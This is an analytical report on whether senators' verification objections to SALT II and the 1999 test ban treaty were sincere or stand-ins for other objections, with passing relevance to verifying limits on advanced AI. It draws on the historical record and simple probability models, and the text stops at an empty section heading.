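# Were Senate verification objections to arms treaties sincere, and would better verification win over opponents of AI restraint?

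## What is the claim about the Senate's verification objections?

The United States can join a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators who vote on it. President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II with the Soviet Union in 1979 to cap both countries' long-range missiles and bombers, and President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 to end nuclear test explosions everywhere. Neither treaty got that consent. Opponents of each told the Senate that other countries could cheat without the United States finding out. Critics replied that the opposing senators' real objection was to the limits themselves, the thaw with Moscow, or the president who had signed, and that they would have voted no even if all cheating could be detected.

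The quarrel was plainest in October 1999. The day after the Senate rejected the test ban treaty, Clinton called the result "partisan politics of the worst kind" and saw in it signs of "a new isolationism". Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, denied that the vote was partisan and said some of the Senate's most thoughtful members had found the treaty unverifiable and "fundamentally flawed". Two days before the vote, when he still hoped for a postponement, Clinton had acknowledged in a letter that a number of senators had "honest disagreements" with him. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* includes both statements and the letter.

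Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, treated the verification objections to SALT II as sincere. He wrote that doubts about verification had done much to doom the treaty and that senators of both parties had raised them.

If the senators who said the two treaties could not be adequately verified were sincere, better monitoring should have won some of them over, and better ways of checking an agreed limit on advanced AI might win over some of its opponents. If the senators were not sincere, better verification would not satisfy opponents like them, because they would find another reason to object.

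### The blocking third

The two-thirds threshold comes from Article II of the Constitution and applies to senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, and 34 senators can block it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the rest of the procedure. The Foreign Relations Committee receives a treaty first and may decline to act on it. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so it can wait years for a Senate more likely to approve it. Before the final vote, senators can attach reservations and understandings by a simple majority. A senator with a specific worry about cheating can therefore try to address it in the Senate's terms of consent before resorting to a vote against the treaty.

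Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, so opponents can win without persuading the country, or even most of the Senate, that limits on nuclear weapons are a bad idea. They need a core of senators who think so, plus a handful who like the idea but doubt it would work in practice. A warning about undetected cheating is well suited to persuading that handful.

Presidents negotiate treaties with the Senate in mind. In *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass observed that negotiators often have to tailor treaties to a few influential senators, whose concerns are very often about verification. Senator Henry Jackson was constantly on the negotiators' minds through both rounds of SALT. Carter could have got around this problem by submitting SALT II as an ordinary agreement, which needs only simple majorities in both houses,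 as Nixon had done with half of the first SALT package in 1972. He kept that option open until late, then gave it up for fear of seeming to evade the Senate.

### How much verification is enough

Arms controllers distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting data by satellite, seismometer, inspection or other means, and verification is using those data and other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping the agreement. Most monitoring relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars, listening posts and seismic stations. The state runs these without the other side's help and would run them anyway for intelligence. On-site inspection needs a party's permission because it puts foreign or international inspectors on that party's territory. For much of the Cold War, the Soviet government regarded American proposals for such inspections as cover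 for spying.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a process in which analysts sort the data and resolve what ambiguities they can, and political leaders then decide whether what remains unclear amounts to a violation and whether it matters. No treaty is 100 per cent verifiable, so an opponent can truthfully say of any arms treaty that some cheating might go undetected. The truth of that objection doesn't show why a given senator raises it.

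Outsiders can seldom check, either. *Politics of verification*, a *World Policy Journal* article with nearly the same title as Krass's study, pointed out that almost all the relevant information is secret, which leaves the public with few facts to judge by and makes the issue useful for manipulating opinion. Both sides exaggerated. Supporters of arms control often boasted that US satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents drew up long lists of Soviet violations and frightening scenarios of future ones.

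The US government has had two official standards for how much doubt about compliance is tolerable. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification had to be "adequate", meaning that US intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a serious military risk, early enough for the country to respond. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, used that standard to defend SALT II. He testified that small violations might stay hidden, but that the United States would discover in time any that were large enough to alter the military balance. One senator said the word "adequately" bothered him and asked how Brown's wife would react if he told her he had been "adequately faithful", to which Brown replied that he supposed it would depend on the alternative.

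Reagan's officials replaced "adequate" with "effective" as the standard for verification. They argued that Moscow had broken treaty terms even where it gained nothing militarily, and that ignoring such violations was politically damaging, so the United States should be able to detect smaller violations too. Dewey considered the new standard more stringent and identified it with on-site inspection. The Congressional Research Service found that the two standards were hard to tell apart in practice once an administration had its own treaty to defend. When Paul Nitze testified in 1988 for Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles, he expressed high confidence, "not perfect confidence", that the Soviets could not secretly field a militarily meaningful force, and Carter's officials could have said much the same. Krass thought the change of word was little more than a symbolic break with previous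 administrations.

When Congress legislated on verification in 1977, the House proposed the word "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it considered that word less ambiguous. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* show that a law of 29 November 1999, less than seven weeks after the test ban vote, removed "adequately". The secretary of state now reports the degree to which an agreement can be verified, and must assume that the other side could use any form of concealment the agreement does not expressly forbid.

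### What the two treaties would have done

SALT II would have limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from the end of 1981. Of these, at most 1,200 could be launchers for ballistic missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and at most 820 of those could be for land-based intercontinental missiles. The treaty relied on national technical means for verification. It also banned both sides from encrypting telemetry, the radio data that a missile sends during a test flight, if doing so would impede verification. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the treaty never came to a vote. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both governments said they would observe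 it anyway, and Reagan ended that policy in May 1986.

The test ban forbids all nuclear explosions, for weapons or any other purpose. Unlike SALT II, it provided for international verification, through a planned network of 321 monitoring stations around the world and a right to request an on-site inspection when a suspicious event had no satisfactory explanation. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 48 for and 51 against, which left the treaty 19 votes short. Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for it. Two decades later the United States had still not ratified it, and during Biden's presidency the Heritage Foundation's *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty* urged senators to oppose it.

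### Krass's version of the claim

The classic statement of the charge comes from Krass's study, which says that concerns about verification are often "surrogates for more substantive objections" to agreements. In this report, a stand-in objection means a complaint of this kind, made by someone who would oppose the agreement even with perfect verification. Krass was writing about rivalry between government agencies, so applying his remark to senators takes a further step. Officials can shape or block a proposal before anyone signs it, while senators mostly judge the finished text, using information from the administration. But Krass also wrote more broadly that, after 40 years of US-Soviet talks, it had never been clear how much concern about verification reflected a wish for lasting agreements and how much was "a convenient device for prolonging negotiations".

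Two episodes from the executive branch give the suspicion a basis. During the SALT I talks, negotiators considered a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can send each to a separate target. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, recalled that President Nixon had directed the delegation to call for on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed such a ban. Nixon "must have known", Smith wrote, that the demand had little or no chance of acceptance. If so, the demand was a way to avoid the ban by getting the Soviets to reject the terms. Smith received the instruction himself, so his account of it is good evidence, but he inferred the motive. Nixon might have given the same order if he sincerely believed that satellites could not verify a MIRV ban. That belief would have had some basis, since according to Dewey, the SALT treaties counted launchers because nobody could verify the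 number of warheads without inspections that the Soviets would not allow.

The Reagan administration's case against a ban on anti-satellite weapons looks less sincere. The administration said publicly that such a ban would be unverifiable. Krass cites a July 1984 *Los Angeles Times* article which concluded that many of the officials involved opposed any anti-satellite pact and used verification as their public argument. He adds that other analysts had made a strong case that a ban would be highly verifiable. The MIRV story has no comparable evidence that the verification problem could be solved. The support is still limited, because the newspaper was interpreting officials' motives and Krass relies on one article in a 1983 newsletter for the technical case.

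Krass also had the nuclear weapons laboratories in mind. Their leading scientists argued against a test ban through the 1950s and 1960s, and encouraged their staff to devise evasion scenarios that would cast doubt on whether a ban could be verified. Yet when a Livermore scientist argued against a ban before a scientific audience in 1983, he gave military and technological reasons and never mentioned verification. Krass declined to call this dishonest. Estimates of how well seismometers can pick out a small explosion have wide margins of error, and someone whose institution depends on testing can believe the pessimistic end of the range in good faith.

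That is one reason he would not treat verification complaints as a sham. He believed that most arms control proposals raised real verification problems, and some of the record supports him. In the test ban talks around 1960, the United States first wanted a right to inspect any seismic event it could not identify. It then asked for 20 inspections a year, later eight, and then seven, with six as an undisclosed fallback. The Soviets offered three. Krass attributes this growing American flexibility largely to improvements in national technical means. A government that used inspection purely as an excuse would have had no reason to reduce its demands as its instruments improved.

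Some objectors fit neither description. Krass describes a school of thought that presumed the Soviets were cheating and wanted proof that they weren't. Its slogan, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", is true by definition and would be equally true of a country hiding nothing. People who think this way may be entirely sincere about verification, and would in principle accept a treaty that met their standard, but no monitoring system can prove the absence of cheating. Better verification therefore won't win their votes, just as it won't win the votes of opponents whose objections are insincere.

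### Limits, détente or the president

The critics' charge bundles together several hidden motives, and they would show up differently in a senator's conduct.

If a senator's real objection is to the treaty's limits, the senator wants the missile it caps or the test it forbids. That should remain true regardless of which party holds the White House or how relations with Moscow stand. Better monitoring would not change the senator's position, but looser limits might.

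Hostility to détente, the policy of relaxing US-Soviet tension that included the SALT agreements, should instead vary with Soviet behaviour. It would extend to dealings with Moscow that involve nothing to verify, harden after events like the invasion of Afghanistan, and lose its point once the rivalry ended. But a sincere fear of cheating also varies with Soviet behaviour. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed the degree of friendship or hostility between the parties among the factors that determine whether verification is adequate. A senator who demanded stricter verification in 1980 than in 1972 may have been using it as a pretext to attack détente, or may just have trusted Moscow less.

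Clinton alleged partisanship in 1999. A partisan senator would reject a treaty from the other party's president but accept a similar one, no easier to verify, from their own. The near party-line vote on the test ban fits that explanation, but it also fits an honest disagreement between the parties about nuclear testing. The charge fits SALT II less well. Of the three senators Krass names as pressing hardest on verification, Henry Jackson and John Glenn were Democrats questioning a Democratic president's treaty, and only Howard Baker was a Republican.

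A senator could hold several of these objections at once, including a real doubt about monitoring. The critics' claim depends on whether the other objections would have been enough for a no vote even if that doubt had gone away.

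## How can a sincere objection be told from a stand-in?

Senators' motives have to be inferred from their speeches, votes, amendments and, occasionally, private papers. Senators who really worry about cheating should leave a different record from those who use verification to cover for some other objection. Four tests can help tell them apart: remedy, consistency, sufficiency and cost. Each test can make a sincere senator look insincere, or the reverse.

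### The four tests

The remedy test is whether opposition ends when someone fixes the defect. A senator who objects that satellites cannot count warheads should soften if the other side lets inspectors count them. Until then, sincere and insincere demands can be worded identically. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Nancy Gallagher describes such a case inside the Reagan administration, which wanted Moscow to accept on-site inspection before serious talks began. Some officials, including by her account Richard Perle and Caspar Weinberger at the Pentagon, took part in arms control only for public relations and were confident that Moscow would refuse. Reagan hoped that fear of falling further behind in the arms race would make Moscow agree. Because they all backed the same demand, only Soviet acceptance could show who had made it sincerely.

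A senator who still objects after the fix may be sincere. O'Neill, a game theorist, points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991) that sharper monitoring picks up smaller things, so a government that used to complain about the number of missiles starts complaining about their details. This looks like hunting for a new excuse, but it may only be the result of seeing more. A senator whose complaint was a pretext can also pass the test, by dropping both the complaint and the opposition because the complaint has become embarrassing to defend.

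Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984) in effect applied the remedy test to a quarter-century of American arms control. Around 1961, nobody knew how the United States could monitor a society as closed as the Soviet Union. Satellites then made monitoring far easier than anyone had expected, yet the steady stream of treaties that followed had only a modest effect on the arms race. Miller concluded that domestic politics had held arms control back as much as anything else. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), writing in *Science & Global Security*, drew a similar lesson from the 1982–1990 talks on verifying nuclear test limits, which they thought showed how people could misuse technical arguments for political ends. But Miller still called verification a major obstacle, and the problem had changed as satellites improved. O'Neill notes that new weapons often cancel the gains from better monitoring,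 and that negotiators had begun with the weapons that were easiest to verify.

The consistency test compares the standards a senator applies to different treaties. Demanding inspectors only for treaties one dislikes looks like bad faith. A 1987 column in *Crisis Magazine* accused conservative critics of a related inconsistency. They had said that nobody could verify the earlier missile agreements, and now they said they had verified that Moscow was breaking them. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because catching some violations doesn't show that you would catch them all.

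The Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed warheads, is the harder case for sceptics. It had no verification provisions of its own, and conservatives didn't ask for any. Christopher Ford, later an assistant secretary of state, defended the conservatives in *Wellen and Ford* (2010), an exchange with a journalist. He argued that both governments wanted the cuts anyway, and that Washington would have made its cuts whatever Russia did. He expected the same conservatives to be much stricter with North Korea, which had both the motive and the means to cheat. If he is right, conservatives applied one standard to two different risks. But anyone can say this about a treaty they favour, so a fair comparison needs treaties with similar stakes and temptations to cheat.

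The most direct test is sufficiency, or whether the objector says he would oppose the treaty even if it could be verified perfectly. Objectors occasionally volunteer this. Gallagher's dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), covers the history up to the Reagan administration's announcement that a comprehensive test ban was not a US priority, even if one could be satisfactorily verified. The announcement was milder than a rejection, but after it nobody could expect better seismometers alone to change the policy.

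Most senators never say whether they would vote for a treaty if its verification were perfect. A senator who uses doubts about monitoring to persuade colleagues has no reason to mention his other objections. He can also safely promise to vote for a perfectly verified treaty, because he will never be offered one. A senator who admits to another objection may still be sincere about verification, since he can hold both.

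Private papers are better evidence here because their writers have no public to persuade. An internal CIA note (August 1985) to the agency's director and his deputy asked why, with a country as hostile and secretive as the Soviet Union, anyone would want limits so sweeping or detailed that they needed on-site inspection. The writer worried about both cheating and the reach of the limits. More inspectors would not have resolved these concerns, but a more modest treaty might have. A senator who thought the same way would fail the remedy test if offered inspection, but might pass it if offered narrower limits.

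The final test is whether a senator keeps to the position when it hurts him, for instance by setting him against his own party's president or an employer in his state. A senator who demands on-site inspection can expect the other side to want it too. Krass cites a senator's remark that the United States was probably unwilling to have communists running around its defence plants. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, answered that he wasn't sure Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. A senator who accepted Soviet inspectors at a missile plant in his state would have shown that inspection mattered to him.

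Taking a position that hurts a politician's standing is good evidence of conviction, but it doesn't show what the conviction is about. A Democrat who fought Carter over SALT II would have damaged his standing in the party equally whether he doubted the monitoring or disliked the limits. A position that does a politician no harm isn't suspicious for that reason, because most politicians joined a party they largely agree with.

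### How an honest senator can demand near-perfect detection

All four tests assume there are two kinds of objector, but Stephen Meyer's article *Verification and risk in arms control* (1984) suggests why that is too simple. Meyer argued that a treaty's verifiability is not fixed, because what people accept as adequate changes with the politics of the day. He proposed asking instead whether undetected cheating is a greater military and political threat than an adversary who is free to arm without limits.

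A simple model makes the comparison concrete. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A senator accepts a treaty if

$$B - C - (1-d)\,qL > 0$$

where B is the benefit of the other side's restraint, C is the cost of one's own, q is the chance that the other side would cheat, d is the chance of detecting the cheating in time, and L is the loss if it goes undetected. "In time" means early enough to respond, as in the so-called Baker-Nitze test that *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, on Ford's New Paradigms Forum, describes.

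Suppose B is 10, q is 0.5 and L is 40. With no monitoring, the senator expects to lose 20 from cheating. If C is 4, the treaty is worth 6 before allowing for cheating, so monitoring has to bring the expected loss below 6, which requires d to be above 0.70. If C is 9, the treaty is worth only 1, and d must be above 0.95. If C is 11, the senator's country gives up more than it gains, and even certain detection would not make the treaty worth having.

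The next table shows how the required chance of detection changes with the senator's suspicion of the other side when B is 10 and L is 40.

| Cost of own restraint (C) | Cheating unlikely (q = 0.1) | Even chance (q = 0.5) | Cheating very likely (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | any d will do | above 0.70 | above 0.83 |
| 9 | above 0.75 | above 0.95 | above 0.97 |
| 11 | no d is enough | no d is enough | no d is enough |

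A senator who puts C at 9 sees a little value in the treaty and would vote for it if the monitoring were good enough, so his objection about verification is sincere. But he requires monitoring so close to certain that a critic could easily think he will never be satisfied. If he comes to value his own country's weapons slightly more, so that C rises to 11, he will oppose the treaty however good the monitoring is, and he can still give the same speech about cheating. Sincere and stand-in objections are therefore two ends of a range, and a senator who sees little value in a treaty can be sincere and still be very near the stand-in end.

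This could happen with real intelligence ratings. According to O'Neill, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said in 1979 that US intelligence had "high confidence" in monitoring when it put the chance of detecting a violation at 90 to 100 per cent. A 92 per cent chance would be more than enough for the senator with C at 4 but too low for the one with C at 9, even if both fully trusted the estimate.

The model leaves out deterrence. A government that expects to get caught is less likely to cheat, so q should fall as d rises. If q starts at 0.5 with no monitoring and falls steadily to zero as detection becomes certain, the senator with C at 9 needs a d of only about 0.78. O'Neill calls it "myopic thinking" to judge a monitoring system as though the other side won't react to it. He also shows that a better system can leave its users less certain when something suspicious turns up, because they have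 more reason to think the other side wouldn't dare cheat. Someone who mainly wants to avoid doubt could then sincerely prefer the worse system. O'Neill adds that a call to eliminate ambiguity is an attractive slogan for people who want to block a worthwhile treaty.

Intrusive inspection can also make a treaty less attractive, because it can raise C. With C at 4 and d at 0.65, a senator values the treaty at −1 and votes no. Putting inspectors in missile factories would raise d to 0.90 and the total to +4 if C stayed at 4. But if he thinks that what foreign inspectors would learn in American factories raises C to 9, the total is −1 again and he still votes no.

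In the model, detected cheating also does no harm, an assumption sceptics have long disputed. Dewey warned that detection is not the same as a swift and firm response, and Ford considers enforcement at least as big a problem as detection. If the United States would act on only 70 per cent of the violations it found, even perfect monitoring would protect it only 70 per cent of the time, and the senator with C at 4 needs more than that. He would still object, and to an observer who counted only sensors and inspectors, he would seem to have refused the remedy he asked for.

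### The sceptics' case for strict standards

Sceptics accused of setting an impossibly high bar for verification can reply that they base it on the other side's record. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Michaela Dodge (2026) argues that the United States keeps its treaties to the letter and even gives up programmes that might violate their spirit, while its adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient. Dewey made the same case against Moscow in 1987, saying that its new SS-25 missile broke SALT II and its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Derek Leebaert (1987), in another Heritage Foundation paper, wanted Congress to be told candidly about both Soviet violations and the limits of American monitoring, and then to decide whether a treaty was acceptable. That advice makes sense only if some imperfectly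 verified treaties might be acceptable.

Ford adds a reason to demand stricter verification as arsenals shrink. When each side had thousands of missiles and bombers, a few dozen hidden missiles or a couple of hundred hidden warheads would hardly have upset the balance. Near zero, a handful could decide a war, and Ford says a warhead would fit in an oil barrel in his driveway. In the model, deeper cuts therefore raise L. If L doubles to 80, the senator with C at 4 needs a detection probability of 0.85 instead of 0.70, so a senator who supported modest cuts could sincerely oppose deep ones.

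These are good reasons for a strict standard, but a record of violations doesn't by itself justify rejecting a treaty however good the monitoring is. Raising the chance of cheating from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the same senator's standard only from 0.70 to 0.83. To reject the treaty at every standard, he must also believe that his own country would give up too much by restraining itself, or that the other side's restraint is worth very little. Some sceptics do. Keith Payne, in the foreword to Dodge's paper, says that hostile authoritarian states will not give up power they consider critical to their goals, and he endorses the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control between hostile states must fail. Anyone who agrees with Gray will oppose agreements with hostile states whatever the monitoring. Dodge's own, milder remedy is a standing team of internal critics to guard against mistakes in the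 negotiating process, which assumes that negotiations will continue.

### Different beliefs as well as hidden motives

According to the preface to Krass's study, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Gallagher likewise found in her dissertation that people who did not want significant arms control made the real difficulties of verification worse to block or shrink an agreement. But she also found a difficulty that would remain even if everybody were honest. Rival states have no authority above them to judge who is complying, and they check on each other in ways that encourage both cheating and spying.

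Her book *The Politics of Verification* (1999) traces nuclear test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She argues that the assumptions about verification behind US policy had shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement, and that supporters had to build coalitions slowly among people with conflicting interests and ideas. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* explains where the differing standards come from. Strategists who thought that secure retaliatory forces kept the peace could accept "adequate" verification, since small-scale cheating would hardly weaken deterrence. Reagan's officials believed that even a small shift in Moscow's favour could be disastrous, so they wanted "effective" verification, which was close to the "foolproof" kind that opponents of all limits had demanded early in the Cold War. On this account, two people can study the same seismic data and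 sincerely disagree about whether the monitoring is good enough.

The two readings predict different effects from better monitoring. If verification complaints are mostly pretexts, fixing the monitoring should change few votes. If Gallagher is right, an agreement succeeds when the key players want it, possibly for different reasons, and believe that workable verification won't be too burdensome. Better monitoring could then win over the senators for whom monitoring was decisive, but not the others. Those senators might be enough to reach the required 67 votes.

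In 2000 and 2001, Gallagher directed the task force that supported the president's special adviser on the test ban (curriculum vitae, 2026), so she is not a neutral observer. She divides many of the treaty's opponents in 1999 into partisans, who would have accepted it from a Republican administration, and "unilateralists", who privately wanted the United States to remain free to test. She cites no source in that passage for what the unilateralists privately wanted, so her division is a hypothesis to check with the tests of sincerity.

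Sceptics also attribute motives to supporters of arms control. In *The Politics of Arms Control* (2020), a speech he gave while in office, Ford argued that parts of the arms control community valued treaties as a badge of belonging to a progressive movement, whatever the treaties did for security. His evidence was that many of them wanted the United States to stay in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after Russia had violated it for most of a decade and more than 30 diplomatic approaches had failed. This applies the sufficiency test to supporters by asking whether they would keep a treaty that the other side was breaking. As usual, the test is inconclusive, because a supporter might sincerely have thought that leaving would free Russia to deploy more missiles openly. Ford acknowledged that his description might not be entirely true of any one person.

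### How much one vote should change an observer's mind

O'Neill uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to explain why reasonable people disagree about whether a country has cheated. Suppose a suspicious satellite photograph is three times as likely if the country is cheating as if it is complying. An analyst who began by thinking cheating 10 per cent likely should now put it at 25 per cent, and one who began at 60 per cent should put it at 82 per cent. They still disagree, although they read the evidence the same way and both reasoned correctly.

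A senator's vote can serve as the same kind of evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a senator's complaint is equally likely to be sincere or a stand-in. The other side then accepts the inspections he asked for, and he still opposes the treaty. A sincere objector might do that 30 per cent of the time, because the fix looks partial or relations have worsened. A senator using the complaint as a stand-in might do it 90 per cent of the time. The chance that the complaint was a stand-in rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If he had supported the treaty instead, it would have fallen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 per cent.

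Suppose the fix arrives together with a new president from the senator's own party. A sincere objector is very likely to support the treaty, say with a probability of 0.9. But a senator who really objected to the previous president has also lost his reason to oppose the treaty, so a stand-in objector might support it with a probability of 0.6. If the senator votes yes, the chance that his complaint was a stand-in falls only from 50 per cent to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40 per cent. An observer therefore learns very little from the vote, even though it appears to pass the remedy test.

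An observer's starting estimate also matters. After the same refusal to accept a fix, an observer who first put the chance of a stand-in at 20 per cent should raise it to 43 per cent, and one who started at 80 per cent should rise to 92 per cent. People may update less fairly than this, since, as Krass observed, states and individuals tend to use evidence to reinforce the attitudes they already have. Both observers should change their estimates most after votes where the monitoring improved while the president, the limits and relations with the other country stayed much the same.

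## What drove the verification objections to SALT II?

The Senate never voted on SALT II, so the evidence about its opponents comes from what they said and did between 1977 and the end of 1979. Early in 1979, the United States lost some of its ability to monitor Soviet missile tests. A few months later, several senators studied the problem and decided the monitoring was good enough. Because the president stayed the same and the treaty's main terms hardly changed, we can see how far each senator's position depended on monitoring.

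### What the United States lost in Iran

The Iranian revolution shut down two American listening posts near the Soviet border, whose radar and receivers had tracked Soviet test missiles at low altitude, soon after launch. In *The Battle over Verification* (1979), a pair of newspaper articles for and against the treaty, Paul Bennett and Charles Kupperman disagreed about how much the loss mattered. Kupperman worked for the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that warned of growing Soviet strength and opposed the treaty. He wrote that the United States could now hardly measure a Soviet booster's power or a missile's throw-weight, the load it can carry. Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought a radar in the Aleutian Islands could still reveal throw-weight by tracking the warheads as they came down. He conceded that the American stations in Turkey missed some valuable data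 because they were older and farther away.

Verifying the treaty's ceilings on launchers did not depend much on the monitoring stations in Iran, because satellites could photograph silos, submarines and bombers. Bennett remarked that critics generally skipped this subject. The loss of the stations mattered more for the limits on what a missile could do. Each side could deploy only one new type of intercontinental missile, so the two governments had to agree how far they could alter an old missile before it counted as new. According to TIME's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, Washington wanted any change in size of more than 5 per cent to count, while Moscow wanted to be free to shrink a missile by up to 12 per cent. American analysts needed precise measurements from test flights to apply a rule that fine.

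Telemetry was another source of such measurements, and the Soviets had begun to encrypt it. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) described a charge that the Soviets had encrypted test data from the SS-20, a mobile missile they might have been able to convert to intercontinental range. In April 1979 encryption was one of the last issues holding up the treaty. The final text banned it only partially, which left room to argue about which data the other side needed. An American complaint about a particular encrypted signal would also have revealed to Moscow which signals US analysts relied on.

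Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979) reported that William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, had sold the Soviets a technical manual for the KH-11 photographic satellite for $3,000. Kupperman argued that Moscow now knew what US satellites could see on each pass.

Carter's officials said they could make up for losing the Iranian posts. One presidential aide told Newsweek, "It doesn't get it all back, but it's sufficient." The officials' options included better equipment in Turkey and flights by U-2 spy planes. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected that the Caucasus Mountains blocked signals from the crucial early part of a missile's flight. The Utah Republican Jake Garn had attended the secret briefings as a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, a speech at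 Hillsdale College in spring 1979, he said that a U-2 could not carry a large enough antenna. He thought the United States could not replace the posts before 1984, a year before the treaty would expire.

Carter's own CIA director, Stansfield Turner, seems to have given a similar date. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979) quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak as saying that Turner had told Congress it would take five years to acquire the capabilities for reliable verification. Turner had no interest in defeating the president's treaty, so his estimate would count for more than Garn's, but the account of it comes from Luttwak, a critic of the treaty.

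The proposed substitutes also depended on other governments. Turkey wanted Soviet consent before it would let U-2s use its airspace. John Warner, a Virginia Republican, pointed out that Moscow did not recognise American listening posts in third countries as national technical means, so the treaty's protection for monitoring might not have covered them.

A senator therefore had good reason to worry about verification in the spring of 1979. But the loss of the Iranian posts doesn't explain the whole campaign, because the Heritage Foundation had published its complaints about verification the previous June, while the posts were still working.

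### John Glenn's condition

John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, had also been asking about verification since before the revolution. In November 1977 he asked the administration for a simple table showing how well the United States could check each weapon system under the treaty. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, a RAND Corporation paper, says that Glenn waited about eight months and got the table only because he kept pressing. A middle-level State Department official delivered it as the work of technical experts, without the backing of the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the CIA director. A senator who wanted verification only as a talking point would have had little reason to press for eight months for a table that might have shown the treaty was easy to check.

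Glenn quarrelled with Carter over the issue in public. In April 1979 he planned to say at the christening of a Trident submarine that the loss in Iran had given him serious doubts, and to propose three ways to make the two countries' monitoring equal. Carter was furious that a senator would suggest bargaining points during the negotiations, and spent half an hour on the phone with him. Glenn dropped both passages. Rosalynn Carter then told the audience at the ceremony that any treaty her husband signed would be verifiable.

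Glenn said repeatedly what would decide his vote. In April, TIME described him as fundamentally for SALT but ready to oppose the treaty if he was not convinced that the United States could verify it. In July he agreed with the Joint Chiefs that the treaty was a "modest but useful" step. Marsh (1979), in *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, an *Aviation Week* article, lists three conditions that he was then considering:

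- Both countries would announce all missile tests in advance, including tests entirely within their own territory, which the treaty did not cover.
- The United States would seek a voluntary agreement not to encrypt telemetry, and if the Soviets refused, it might encrypt whatever they encrypted.
- The administration would notify Senate committees when either side took a complaint to the joint commission that dealt with questions of compliance.

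In October he asked the Foreign Relations Committee to require the Soviets to agree to give advance notice of tests and not to interfere with American monitoring of telemetry. The committee rejected both proposals, the one on notice by 10 votes to 5. Guidry (1979) reported in the *Washington Star* article *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* that some observers thought the proposals might be "killer amendments", the administration's term for changes that would force it into long and perhaps fruitless renegotiation with Moscow.

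This is the best argument against Glenn's sincerity, since a senator who wanted to kill the treaty quietly could have chosen the same amendments. But he did not treat their defeat as a reason to vote no. He told reporters he was disappointed but encouraged, and that his vote still depended on whether the United States could rebuild the capability it had lost, which he thought might happen in time for him to support the treaty that year. The administration could have done much of the rebuilding without any Soviet concession, whereas Nixon's demand for on-site inspection of multiple-warhead missiles needed Soviet consent, which he probably knew he would not get.

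Glenn was the clearest example in the debate of a conditional opponent, someone who opposes an agreement as it stands but would accept it with good enough verification. Platt says Glenn eventually opposed the treaty partly because he doubted the executive branch's ability to monitor it. Platt also thought the careless handling of the table had added to Glenn's doubts. If so, new equipment might not have won Glenn over unless he also trusted the officials who told him how well it worked.

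### What happened when senators became satisfied with the monitoring

The Senate Intelligence Committee produced a secret 14-volume study of verification in 1979. One observer told Marsh that it presented information on both sides and senators could read it either way. Joseph Biden, a Delaware Democrat, reviewed it and decided the treaty was verifiable. James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, announced the same conclusion.

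Barry Goldwater, the Arizona Republican, also reviewed the study. Despite his earlier doubts about verification, he announced in July that the treaty was verifiable and that he would vote against it anyway. He told *Aviation Week* that his judgement rested partly on his own knowledge of electronics. His case comes close to an ideal remedy test, because his doubt about monitoring went away while the terms, the president and his vote stayed the same. He evidently had other objections that were enough by themselves to make him oppose the treaty.

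Goldwater's announcement also makes it hard to accuse him of using verification as a pretext, because he gave up a useful argument during the treaty fight when he could have kept quiet about the study. His earlier doubts may have been real, even though they turned out not to matter to his vote.

Marsh reported that as senators grew more confident about verification, the debate shifted to demands for higher defence spending. Sam Nunn of Georgia, who led those demands, was not one of the senators who had just changed their minds about monitoring, so the shift is not clear evidence that they were looking for another excuse. Nunn wanted defence spending to rise by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation in return for his support. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, had similar concerns about American strength. He endorsed the treaty in October after Carter assured him in writing that he would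 press ahead with new weapons, including the MX missile. When several groups have different conditions, meeting one group's condition shifts the debate to another's, even if no senator has changed his reasons.

### Garn, Jackson, Tower and Nitze

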